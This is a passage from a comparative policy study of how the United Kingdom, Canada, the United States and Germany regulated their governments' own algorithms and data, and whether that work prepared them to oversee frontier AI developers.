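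The states' size and wealth are an obvious alternative explanation. Dougherty reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A developer can't easily abandon customers in all three, so these states can expect companies to comply with laws that a small state might hesitate to pass.

Comparing more states would not fix this for several years, because there are too few frontier laws. The backgrounds of the people who review the reports in New York and Illinois would be better evidence, as in California. If North Carolina's Senate Bill 735 leaves committee, researchers could ask whether anyone from the agencies' oversight teams helps legislators with it.

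## The United Kingdom: transparency records and a separate AI institute

The United Kingdom set up a team to study frontier models in April 2023, ten months before it told government departments they would have to publish details of their own algorithms. Without prior practice in internal-use rules, it built a testing body with about eight times CAISI's budget. This is a useful check on the American cases because it suggests that such practice isn't essential for frontier oversight.

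### What departments have to publish

Britain's main internal-use rule is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. The government publishes the records online. The standard was voluntary from November 2021 and became mandatory for central government in February 2024. UKAuthority's *Whitehall departments to conform to algorithm transparency standard* reports that the government announced the change in its response to a consultation on regulating AI. The requirement for departments therefore came out of the wider debate about AI regulation rather than leading to it.

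Every record has a short description for the general public and a more detailed explanation of how the tool works, what it is for and what effects it has. During the pilot, the government published only the short description and intended to share the detailed explanation on request, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). It now publishes both.

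The minister Ian Murray told MPs in a written answer that records must cover human oversight, technical specifications and risk assessments (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Suppliers must provide enough information for the record, with some exemptions for commercial secrets. An AI company that sells to a department may therefore have to explain its product, much as it would under OMB's purchasing rules.

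Departments must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Tools for purely internal work are usually exempt. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives examples of tools with records, such as the supercomputer that produces weather forecasts, a tool that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit, and a system that issues energy rebates automatically. About a tenth of the tools on the register only apply fixed rules. Officials who write these records learn to explain software clearly, but little of that software resembles a frontier model.

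### From six records to 125

For years, few records were published. The Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, had 59 by May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, so there were only about six in spring 2024. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinize public spending, complained in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that there were only 33 in January 2025. The minister Feryal Clark reported over 70 that July, according to Parallel Parliament. By about April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

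In November 2025, four months after Clark's answer, Murray told MPs in response to a question about transparency that the government had published "over 36" records. That was technically true, but it doesn't fit the count of 70. The number may have come from the Government Digital Service's post in May, which mentioned 26 recent records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies. If so, it was out of date and covered only part of the register.

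The government did meet a more meaningful target. By the end of 2025 it had published records, as promised, for every relevant tool that departments had identified by that March, although the promise left out the many public bodies attached to departments. The total is still tiny beside the thousands of entries in the US inventory, but American agencies have to list internal uses too. When an MP asked in early 2026 whether the government kept a register of all its AI systems, Murray replied by describing the transparency records (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The British government therefore seems to have no full public list of its own AI systems.

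### Who checks the records?

A senior official in each body is responsible for keeping its transparency records accurate and current, but Pi and colleagues found no external verification and no formal penalty for a missing record. A department can use a tool without publishing a record for it.

In 2022 the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces published a record for a tool that would help officers judge the risk of further domestic abuse. In it they listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had neither added the assessment nor updated the record, and Pi and colleagues learned only from other sources that the tool was on hold. The mandatory scheme does not cover local police, but a department that it does cover could neglect a record in the same way, because it decides for itself which changes are big enough to report and has no fixed deadline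 for reporting them.

In February 2025 the government added transparency records to its digital spending controls, the conditions that departments must meet when they buy technology (PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) quotes the new wording). This gives officials a financial reason to publish a record, but not necessarily to make it accurate.

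In March 2026 the Government Digital Service analysed how well the records increased public understanding and trust (*Working in the open*). People can trust a record that is wrong, so an audit like the ones GAO carried out on the American inventories would be more useful for oversight.

### A shortage of skilled staff

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 87 government bodies for a report in March 2024. Only 37 percent had deployed AI, while 70 percent were piloting or planning it. Seventy percent said that difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier to adoption. These answers are the bodies' own accounts rather than a test of their staff's abilities, but other figures also suggest a shortage of AI skills.

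The Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that around half of the digital and data jobs in civil service recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled the year before. Technical architects, who design computer systems, earned about £30,000 a year less than they would in the private sector. Digital and data staff made up 5.4 percent of the civil service, compared with 8 to 12 percent of the workforce in private companies. The government also relied too heavily on contractors for the more technical jobs. MPs doubted that the planned reforms would succeed where earlier ones had failed.

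They also found that the government had no systematic way to collect what departments learned from AI pilots. This is a serious problem if government use of AI is meant to build expertise for frontier oversight. If what a tax official learns about a chatbot doesn't reach the welfare department, it is unlikely to reach a laboratory that tests frontier models.

Progress since then has been slow. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarizes an update that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sent the committee in May 2026. DSIT marked the recommendation on skills as complete, but the committee had only asked it to explain its reforms and how it would monitor them, which it could do without filling any jobs. The department delayed a framework for buying AI from January to September 2026, and work on putting digital experts on departments' boards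 from June to December.

The committee has also returned to the subject of training. Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, warned that civil servants would not become "magically more productive" just because the government bought AI for their computers, according to City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens*.

### How Britain built the institute

The government addressed its shortage of frontier expertise by creating a new team instead of relying on the existing civil service. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for the team, which soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. He later reported that the department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

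Hogarth hired from universities and AI companies. Yarin Gal, a professor at Oxford, became research director. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. They said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change left its work with less in common with the transparency standard, which exists largely because the public worries about unfair decisions.

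By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for AI testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This money may be spread over several years, so the full amount can't be added to the yearly budget.

The same announcement included £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The offer is generous and will probably help the research, but the British government will now depend on gifts from two companies whose models it tests.

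### Did the transparency work help?

Publishing transparency records can hardly have helped the institute much at the start. When Hogarth was hiring his first researchers, public bodies had published fewer than ten. The US inventory already had hundreds of entries, yet Britain built a much larger testing institute than the US did. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, and Britain's choice probably owed a lot to the personal interest that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, took in AI safety. But Britain's case still shows that a government can build a strong testing body without years of experience in listing its own AI.

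The people who ran the institute came from outside the transparency team, and none of the scientists named above worked on the transparency standard. One of the current directors, Henry de Zoete, advised Sunak on AI. He and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Junior staff are harder to trace. Someone from the transparency team could have moved to the institute unnoticed, and a few such people could have been useful, for instance in writing reports that ministers can understand.

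The two bodies' methods have little in common, since the institute tests models and the transparency team gets officials to describe tools they already have. According to the Government Digital Service, the transparency standard was developed through public consultation, pilots and reviews by government data experts, and the 2025 version drew on feedback from people who had used the template. This version suits large language models better than earlier ones did, but describing a model in a template is very different from testing what it can do.

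The standard also gave the institute no authority. It is an administrative policy with no basis in statute, so it contains no legal duties that lawmakers could copy into a frontier bill. The spending controls have some force, but only over public bodies. The institute has to persuade developers to give it access.

### One department for both

During the institute's first year, the Cabinet Office did much of the work on government AI through the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the public sector. DSIT housed the institute and was responsible for AI policy in the wider economy. The National Audit Office warned that the two departments had not integrated their work well. After the July 2024 election, the new government moved all three digital teams into DSIT, according to DSIT's account of how it is run.

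Officials told the Public Accounts Committee that the move would align government adoption of AI with policy for the whole economy. For example, companies could voluntarily adopt standards written for the public sector. This is close to the theory that rules for a government's own use of AI prepare it to regulate companies, and British officials have rarely made a similar argument. But they were describing voluntary standards for companies in general, not duties on frontier developers.

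The move came too late to explain how the institute got its staff or its methods. The number of transparency records nearly quadrupled in the 15 months after January 2025, and the move may have contributed. But departments also faced the new spending rule and a public deadline, and either could have caused the increase.

Two teams in the same department may not share a purpose. On the day the government published ten new transparency records in January 2025, Clark told a reporter that the previous government had concentrated too much on "doomsday scenarios" and not enough on AI's opportunities, according to PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025). She was promoting one part of DSIT's work on AI while playing down the worries that had led to the AI institute.

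It would make more sense for the institute to share its expertise with departments than the reverse. The institute has the testers that departments can't recruit, and since 2024 it has offered Inspect, its software for testing models, for free. A department could use Inspect to check a chatbot before letting the public talk to it, but it is unclear whether many have done so. A DSIT letter from January 2025 names the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI as the bodies that were helping departments with generative AI. Britain has announced nothing as definite as CAISI's agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI for American agencies.

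The arrangement may already be changing. By November 2026 the responsible House of Commons committee was overseeing a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, although the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT. If ministers separate the digital teams from the institute again, researchers could study whether losing the connection affects the work of either.

### Still no frontier law

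Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but more than two years later the party had not passed any. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government wanted to be seen as a world leader in regulating AI but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The government is moving faster on narrower measures. It plans some changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

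*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules. The missing measures include a legal power to get access to models, independent verification of developers' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop a dangerous system. California has already legislated on incident reporting and whistleblowers, though it relies on an emergency office with far less technical expertise than the British institute.

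One argument for leaving the institute without legal powers is that developers may show more to researchers who can't punish them, and Britain has few other ways to learn what American companies are building. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps the country in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but that its position is getting more delicate as calls for regulation grow. But a developer is most likely to refuse access when it has something to hide. Parliament could keep the institute as a research body and give a separate regulator the power to demand access, though the regulator would need to borrow the institute's staff to understand what it received.

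### A register that companies must join

Pi and colleagues compared the British records with China's register of algorithms, known as *Beian* (roughly "filing"), using official documents and the entries in both. Their main finding is that a register's design determines what it can do. Britain's discloses information to the public, while China's works as an approval before release and also gives regulators an overview of the industry and a structure to which they can add new rules.

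| | British transparency records | China's filing system |
|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Central departments and some other public bodies | Companies offering AI services to the public |
| When | No approval needed before use | Before launch |
| Who checks | The organization itself | Regulators |
| Deadline for changes | None specified | Ten working days |
| Penalty for not registering | None | Blocked launch, removal, fines or, in extreme cases, prosecution |
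| What the public can see | Both parts of the record, in a searchable database | A brief summary, in downloadable documents |

The Chinese system started in 2022 with the algorithms that recommend videos and news. Regulators then extended it to AI-generated images and voices, and later to large language models. Companies with large models must submit extra material, including their test questions and lists of blocked keywords, and go through rounds of consultation and testing with local officials. By November 2025 the register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations, and nearly 88 percent concerned generative AI.

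Even the thin public summaries can be informative in bulk. DeepSeek first appeared in the register in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. A foreign government watching the register would have had a small hint, though it would have had to pick DeepSeek out from thousands of other companies. The totals also need care, since Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, which presumably encourages companies to register more.

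China's register covered companies' algorithms from the beginning. Although it may look like the best example of a register that grew into frontier oversight, Chinese officials gained their experience by regulating companies. Any success they have had therefore doesn't support the idea that a government should start by regulating its own use of AI.

The system may not be much of a success. Pi and colleagues could not observe how regulators check what companies submit, or whether the regulators have the skills to do it, and they deliberately did not judge whether either register works. The keyword lists also show that the system is partly there to control what people can read. A model could pass that kind of review and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

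### What would make the British records useful for oversight?

Pi and colleagues argue that a register supports oversight only if registration is mandatory, somebody verifies the entries, and failure to comply has consequences. The British standard makes registration mandatory for central government. In 2022, a House of Lords committee asked for the other two conditions, in the form of regular reviews of the entries and some kind of penalty for missing or incomplete ones.

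The content of the records is a smaller problem. Das and colleagues cite research on registers in 72 countries, which found that they rarely include questions about risks, appeals or outside evaluation. Britain's register at least includes questions about risks.

Requiring approval before a department uses a tool would be the most drastic change. Reviewers would have to test tools and sometimes reject them, which is much closer to frontier oversight than editing a template. But a government that can't fill half its digital jobs would probably have a long queue of tools awaiting approval, and departments would be tempted to describe their tools as internal to avoid review.

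Pi and colleagues also discuss a proposal to link the records to incident reports, which would cost less. If every record named the model and version behind the tool, officials could quickly find every public service affected by a flaw in one model, which the US inventory doesn't allow. They could also trace a run of strange decisions in several departments to a fault in the one model they all use, and then raise it with the developer. Overseeing the government's own use of AI would then help it oversee developers too.

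A public list of which services run on which model would also help attackers. One possible answer comes from the pilot, which kept the more detailed part of each record off the public website. The government could publish most of that part, as it does now, and share the sensitive fields only with the institute and the security agencies.

The institute could start by testing ten tools a year from the register and publishing whether their records were accurate. Departments would get help from testers they can't afford to hire, and the institute would see how models behave in ordinary use.

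## Canada: a pioneering directive and a failed law for companies

Canada did almost the reverse of Britain. It has had binding rules for its departments' automated decisions since 2019, longer than any other government studied here, but it still has no law on frontier developers. If regulating the government's own use of AI prepares it to oversee AI companies, Canada should have been unusually well prepared.

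The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that manages federal spending and administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments. A separate body, the industry department (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), wrote the bill to regulate companies.

### How the directive works

The directive covers any system that makes, or helps officials make, an administrative decision about a client. An administrative decision is one made under legal powers that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as refusing a benefit. The directive applies only to systems in production. A department fills in the directive's scored questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before launch.

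Suppose a border agency wants software that picks travelers for questioning. The table shows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's actual maximum score for each area of risk, next to invented scores for this software.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Border tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 18 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 13 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 44 |
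| Data | 16 | 55 | 41 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 136 |

The tool scores 136 out of 169, or 80 percent, which puts it in Level IV, the highest. If the agency earns at least 62 of the 77 points for mitigation, a 15 percent deduction lowers the score to 115.6 points, or 68 percent, which is Level III.

The main duties at each level show what the agency gains from this:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
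|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Can be automated | Can be automated | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | Treasury Board |

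The agency would need one fewer reviewer, and its own top official, rather than the Treasury Board, could approve the tool. Both changes would depend on a questionnaire that the agency scores itself. Consultation is worth only 10 of the mitigation points, so in principle the agency could consult no one and still earn the deduction.

The questionnaire reflects the problems of a benefits office or a border post. Questions about impact and data account for 63 percent of the risk points, and questions about the algorithm for 9 percent. This weighting makes sense when the main worry is an unfair decision, since even a simple formula can do great harm if it wrongly cuts off someone's income. Someone assessing a frontier model would mostly want to know what the model can do, and might want to know it well before release, when Canada's directive would not yet apply.

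When a department uses proprietary software, the directive requires the government to keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or enforcement action, and to let outsiders review it. This right would be valuable in frontier oversight, and California's SB 53 does not give it to the state. The directive also requires vendors to deliver every released version of the software to the department. That requirement is hard to apply to a chatbot that runs on a developer's own servers, and few frontier developers would hand over their model weights.

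### Revisions and compliance

The Secretariat has tightened the directive since it was introduced. The 2021 version required departments to complete an assessment before launch and update it when the system changed. Departments must now also publish the results before launch and review them on a schedule. After the directive's third review, existing systems got a transition period to meet requirements on explanations, bias testing, data governance, expert review and gender-based analysis. Treasury Board staff have therefore practised writing and correcting AI rules several times, which is useful experience for any regulator.

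Departments' compliance looks much worse. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites research from Western University that found published government assessments for only about 12 of 303 automated tools, or 4 percent. The directive probably did not cover some of the others, because they were older or were not used in decisions about clients. Even so, 12 is a small number after several years of mandatory assessments. The Treasury Board can impose consequences under the Financial Administration Act, but this evidently has not put much pressure on departments.

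### What the federal register leaves out

In November 2025 Canada published its first government-wide AI register, which lists 409 systems from 42 organizations. Most of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies do not appear in it. About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees, and 44 percent were still in development.

Das and colleagues examined what every entry disclosed about the technology, the bureaucracy around it and the people using it. They found plenty about technical capabilities and efficiency, but very little about how staff learn to use a system, how they should weigh its output or how often it might be wrong. They also found few completed impact assessments.

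The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travelers and goods, draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is a hint or effectively an order to search someone.

Chinook, the immigration department's well-known tool for processing visa applications, does not appear under that name. It may appear under another name, or the department may not have counted it as AI.

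The study covers only what departments wrote down, so these gaps don't prove that officials lack judgment or training. But the register can't help the government find its experienced people, which it would need to do before borrowing them for frontier oversight.

The figures on who builds the systems are more encouraging. Departments developed 43 percent of them in-house, and outside vendors supplied 38 percent. The broadcasting and telecommunications regulator built a chatbot called CANChat on large language models, and several other departments have adopted or adapted it. Its developers presumably learned a good deal about how these models fail. But they learned it by building the chatbot, and the directive may not have applied to it, since an internal chatbot usually makes no decisions about clients.

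### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

In June 2022 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten Canada's privacy law for companies. AIDA would have made companies assess whether their AI systems were "high-impact". For those that were, companies would have had to reduce and monitor the risks, publish plain-language descriptions of the systems and tell the minister about serious harm. AIDA excluded federal government institutions.

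| | Directive | AIDA as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal departments | Companies, mainly in interprovincial or international trade |
| Risk categories | Four levels, set by a published score | One "high-impact" category, for later regulations to define |
| Who assesses the risk | The department | The company |
| Who oversees it | Treasury Board Secretariat | The industry minister, helped by a commissioner from the same department |
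| Penalties | Internal government measures | Fines of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, and more for the worst offenses |

From the start, the missing definition left companies unable to tell whether the law would cover them. In the fall of 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that listed classes of high-impact systems, such as those used in hiring, health care and policing. He also proposed more independence for the commissioner and separate duties for general-purpose AI systems, which were the part of the plan closest to frontier oversight.

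The House of Commons industry committee never voted on AIDA's clauses. It started with the privacy half of the bill in 2024 and did not finish it. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended, which killed every bill that had not yet passed.

### Did the drafters learn from the directive?

The text of AIDA gives little sign that its drafters drew on the directive. By 2022 the Treasury Board had published a questionnaire, a scoring method and four defined impact levels, all free for anyone to reuse. The drafters could have adapted these for companies, or at least used the directive's areas of impact as a first definition of "high-impact", but they left the term undefined. Both schemes start with self-assessment and set stricter requirements for riskier systems, but so do many other laws on AI and product safety.

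The two departments may have talked more than the bill suggests. If Treasury Board officials advised on the regulations that were supposed to follow, their advice would have been lost when the bill failed. Drafters also had a reason to avoid the directive's terms. Many of them come from administrative law, which requires a government to give reasons for refusing a benefit and offer a way to challenge the refusal, and a company that sells a model to thousands of customers usually makes no such decision itself.

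Civil society groups objected that AIDA left out government bodies, including those whose AI could most harm people's rights, and that its regulator would sit inside a department responsible for promoting the AI industry. Das and colleagues describe the result as a patchwork of codes, guidelines and directives that apply unevenly to government and companies. Because Canada has no AI law for companies, they consider the register compensation for weak regulation, not a model for other countries.

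There was a fair case for leaving departments out of AIDA, because they already had rules and including them would have further delayed a slow bill. But the directive is weaker than a statute because the Treasury Board can change it without a vote in Parliament, and nobody can fine a department for ignoring it.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

Canada's institute for frontier AI came from diplomacy. The Logic, a business news site, reports that Champagne first signalled interest in one at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced theirs. His briefing note, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), also places the institute in the context of that summit and the one in Seoul. Neither the note nor the press release for the launch, the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence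 Safety Institute* (2024), mentions the Treasury Board or the directive.

The institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, less than CAISI's US$10 million and a small fraction of what Britain spends. Its office in the industry department handles policy and international work, but others do most of the research, so the institute will employ few testers of its own. CIFAR, which funds scientists at universities and the national AI institutes, received C$27 million. This leaves C$23 million, or under C$5 million a year, for the office and for projects at the National Research Council, the government's main research agency.

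When the Canadian AI Safety Institute launched, the government had not decided whether it would test models before release, according to The Logic. Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* questioned whether the institute would focus on the most serious risks of new models and whether it would work on policy at all.

The National Research Council is the only visible link between the institute and the directive. The directive lists the Council's experts among those who can review a Level IV system, and the institute relies on the Council for projects on government priorities like cybersecurity. If the same scientists reviewed departments' riskiest systems and then moved on to frontier models, Canada would have an example of experience with government AI carrying over to frontier AI. The effect is probably small at best. Few assessments of any level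 exist, and the Council's president said at the launch that it had worked on applied AI for more than 20 years, much longer than the directive has existed.

In its national AI strategy of June 2026, Canada promised C$50 million to expand the institute and publish evaluations of AI models, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. In October, Canada and Britain renewed a partnership on AI security and agreed to explore staff exchanges and joint evaluations. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), describes Canada as contributing research strengths and Britain as contributing expertise in testing. So although Canada has made its departments assess their AI since 2019, it is looking for help with testing from Britain, which started with a separate institute.

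### What the government has proposed since

The Liberals won the April 2025 election under a new prime minister, Mark Carney, but have not brought AIDA back. Their 2026 strategy aims for 250,000 jobs and a national supercomputer but gives no concrete timelines for safety regulation (Stan (2026), *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*). Canada has also joined international statements, including a November declaration on AI safety and security that Anthropic and OpenAI also signed (Nichols (2026), *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

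Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is the nearest thing to a law for developers. The government introduced it on June 10, 2026, and it would cover AI chatbots as well as social media. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, chatbot services would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behavior, have emergency measures for users in crisis, and publish safety plans. A new Digital Safety Commission could audit them and order them to comply. It could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). Those are the same figures as in AIDA.

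The bill only partly covers the risks of frontier models. It lists seven kinds of harmful content, including child abuse material, incitement to violence and terrorist content. A chatbot that helped someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid might fall under one of the duties, but the bill does not address these dangers directly. The bill applies to services that people use, so a company could train a very dangerous model and have no duties until it offered the model to the public. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026).

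Many of those details are still undecided. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet or to the future commission (Geist (2026), *Regulator First, Rules Later*). In defence, one MP argued that settling everything in the text would take 1,500 pages, which Geist finds implausible (*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). AIDA's critics complained similarly about its missing definition.

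The Government of Canada argues that a new commission is the best way to have technical expertise "ready and available". This suggests it doesn't think seven years of the directive have already produced the right experts. The commission could still hire experts from the Treasury Board, but the bill is the culture minister's, and the commission's main subject is online harm. In early December the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, and changes were likely, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

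### Why the early start did not lead to a law

AIDA died on January 6, 2025, when the session ended after the committee ran out of time on a privacy bill. This immediate cause was unrelated to what officials knew about AI, and a version of AIDA modeled on the directive in every detail would have failed for the same reason.

The end of the session was bad luck for AIDA's supporters, but it explains less about why the government did not try again in the following two years. The same party stayed in power and had the old text, the proposed amendments and the committee's evidence, but chose other priorities. Experience with rules for its own use of AI does not seem to have made the government any keener to regulate companies.

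AIDA probably borrowed so little from the directive because separate departments handled the two. That separation is a weaker explanation for why Canada has no law. Britain put its transparency team and its AI institute in one department and has not passed a frontier law either. California passed one even though its technology department had almost no part in drafting it.

The difference in subject matter helps explain why the institute looked to universities and Britain for expertise. It explains less about AIDA, because the bill largely covered hiring, health care and similar uses, where the directive's questions about data, fairness and human review would have been relevant.

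That overlap is the best reason to think Canada missed an opportunity. The vague definition drew criticism for more than a year before Champagne proposed to fix it, and the committee then had to consider a different bill from the one MPs had debated. Starting from the Treasury Board's levels might have saved the drafters some of that time. The bill would probably still have failed, because the committee was stuck on privacy when the session ended.

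## Two earlier cases: government data and government computer security

Most rules on governments' own AI are less than a decade old, so their long-term effects are still unknown. Government data and government computer security have been regulated for longer. American rules on the government's own records mostly stayed within government, but rules on its own computers helped build agencies that now work closely with private companies. Two of those agencies, the NSA and CISA, have leading roles in the 2026 program for testing frontier models.

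### How the Privacy Act lost its private half

In 1973 an advisory committee at the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a "Code of Fair Information Practice" for all automated personal data systems, public and private. The code would ban secret systems of personal records and let people see their records, correct them and stop organizations from reusing them for other purposes without their consent.

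Senator Sam Ervin's privacy bill of May 1974 followed this advice. As introduced, it covered every government body and private organization that kept a personal information system, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974). It would have let a federal board order violators to stop. By September the committee had limited the bill to federal agencies and some systems run under federal grants or contracts. It had also replaced the board with a commission that could investigate but not issue such orders.

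The American Civil Liberties Union, which supported wider coverage, pointed out that the five largest credit-reporting companies held files on 54 million people. Business groups objected to the cost and argued that Congress had not studied private files enough and that a law on credit reporting already existed. The committee agreed that it lacked the time and investigators to write good rules for the private sector. Alan Westin, who had directed a major study of data banks, also opposed full coverage because he thought registering tens or hundreds of thousands of files was impractical.

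The commission lost most of its remaining power in December. Relyea (2002) explains in *The Privacy Act* that the House and Senate had only a few weeks to reconcile their bills, so committee staff negotiated a compromise. The main concession was to make the commission a temporary study group and give OMB oversight without authority to enforce the law. President Ford signed the Privacy Act on December 31, 1974.

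Congress regulated how some companies handled personal data before it regulated how the government did. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people rights over their credit files, and Relyea notes that the Privacy Act's rights to see and correct records are similar. If Congress copied anything here, it probably adapted a rule for companies to cover agencies.

Arthur Miller, a law professor, had expected influence in the other direction. He testified in 1971 that once the government had standards for federal systems, it would eventually have to apply them to some private systems. Congress asked the new study commission whether the government should do so.

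### What the study commission learned

The Privacy Protection Study Commission decided that it had to find out how well the Privacy Act worked before it could say whether Congress should extend the Act to companies. Its staff conducted hundreds of interviews, and *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977) reports the results. Supporters of rules for the government's own use of AI hope for this kind of learning. But the commission concluded that Congress should not extend the Act in its existing form to companies.

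It reasoned that customers and lawsuits could push companies to behave well, while agencies felt little of this pressure. It also argued that federal agencies followed fairly uniform procedures but companies did not, so holding companies to a single set of rules would require broad regulation and give the government an unprecedented role in monitoring information. Some duties would not transfer at all. For example, the Act restricts agencies from recording how people exercise their First Amendment rights, and applying that restriction to every private organization might itself be unconstitutional.

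The commission also thought the Act needed major changes to work even for agencies, whose compliance it called "neither deplorable nor exemplary". Most of the problem came from the Act's definition of the records it covered, which included only those that an agency retrieved by a person's name or another identifier. An agency could search by other characteristics and find the same person without triggering the Act's protections. OMB's "principal basis" test for high-impact AI has a similar weakness, since an agency can avoid duties by the way it describes a system.

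The Act seems to have cost less than expected, which might have encouraged Congress to go further. OMB had predicted that it would cost $200 million to $300 million a year, plus $100 million to set up. OMB later estimated that agencies had spent about $29 million on setup and $37 million in the first year. Businesses had also warned in 1974 that costs would be high. The agencies' experience was a reason to doubt those warnings, although companies' costs could have been different.

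The Privacy Protection Study Commission recommended separate rules for companies in each industry, using existing regulators where possible. It preferred voluntary action on mailing lists and most employment records. It also proposed a permanent privacy body with enforcement powers over federal agencies only.

President Jimmy Carter adopted much of this approach. His *National Privacy Policy Message to the Congress* (1979) proposed laws on medical, financial and research records, asked employers to adopt voluntary standards, and promised not to create "any new regulatory structures". The medical bill failed, and most hospitals and insurers did not have to follow national privacy rules until 2003. The voluntary approach also disappointed the commission's former chairman, David Linowes. His follow-up study found that more than half of the largest employers still did not tell workers what records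 they kept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Persistence of Prying Eyes*.

The Federal Trade Commission eventually became the main federal privacy regulator for companies because it already policed unfair and deceptive business practices. OMB had overseen agencies' privacy practices since 1974, but that did not make it a regulator of companies. New York likewise chose an existing business regulator, its financial regulator, to oversee frontier AI developers.

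The government learned from the Privacy Act mainly that it should not copy the Act when regulating companies. That lesson was useful, but it provided little basis for an agency that could oversee them.

### Hesse's commissioner

The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, according to the Compendium of Cultural Policies & Trends. The law created a data protection commissioner, who at first supervised only the state's public bodies. The state parliament elects the commissioner, and only a court can remove them, according to the City of Wiesbaden. In 1977, West Germany passed a national law that covered companies as well as federal agencies. It took effect in 1978.

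The German sequence fits the hopeful theory better than the American sequence does. The national legislators could draw on Hesse's working law and several years of reports from there. But the federal interior ministry had already commissioned a study of data protection by 1971, before Hesse's commissioner had much experience to offer. Sweden's 1973 law covered both government and companies from the start, so a country did not need to regulate its own government first. Hesse's experience probably helped the national legislators, but they would probably have passed a law without it.

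The commissioner did not supervise companies for another three decades. The national law left that job to authorities in each state, and Hesse gave it to a different part of its government. In 2010 the European Union's highest court ruled that the German authorities supervising companies had to be fully independent of government. Hesse moved the work to the commissioner the next year.

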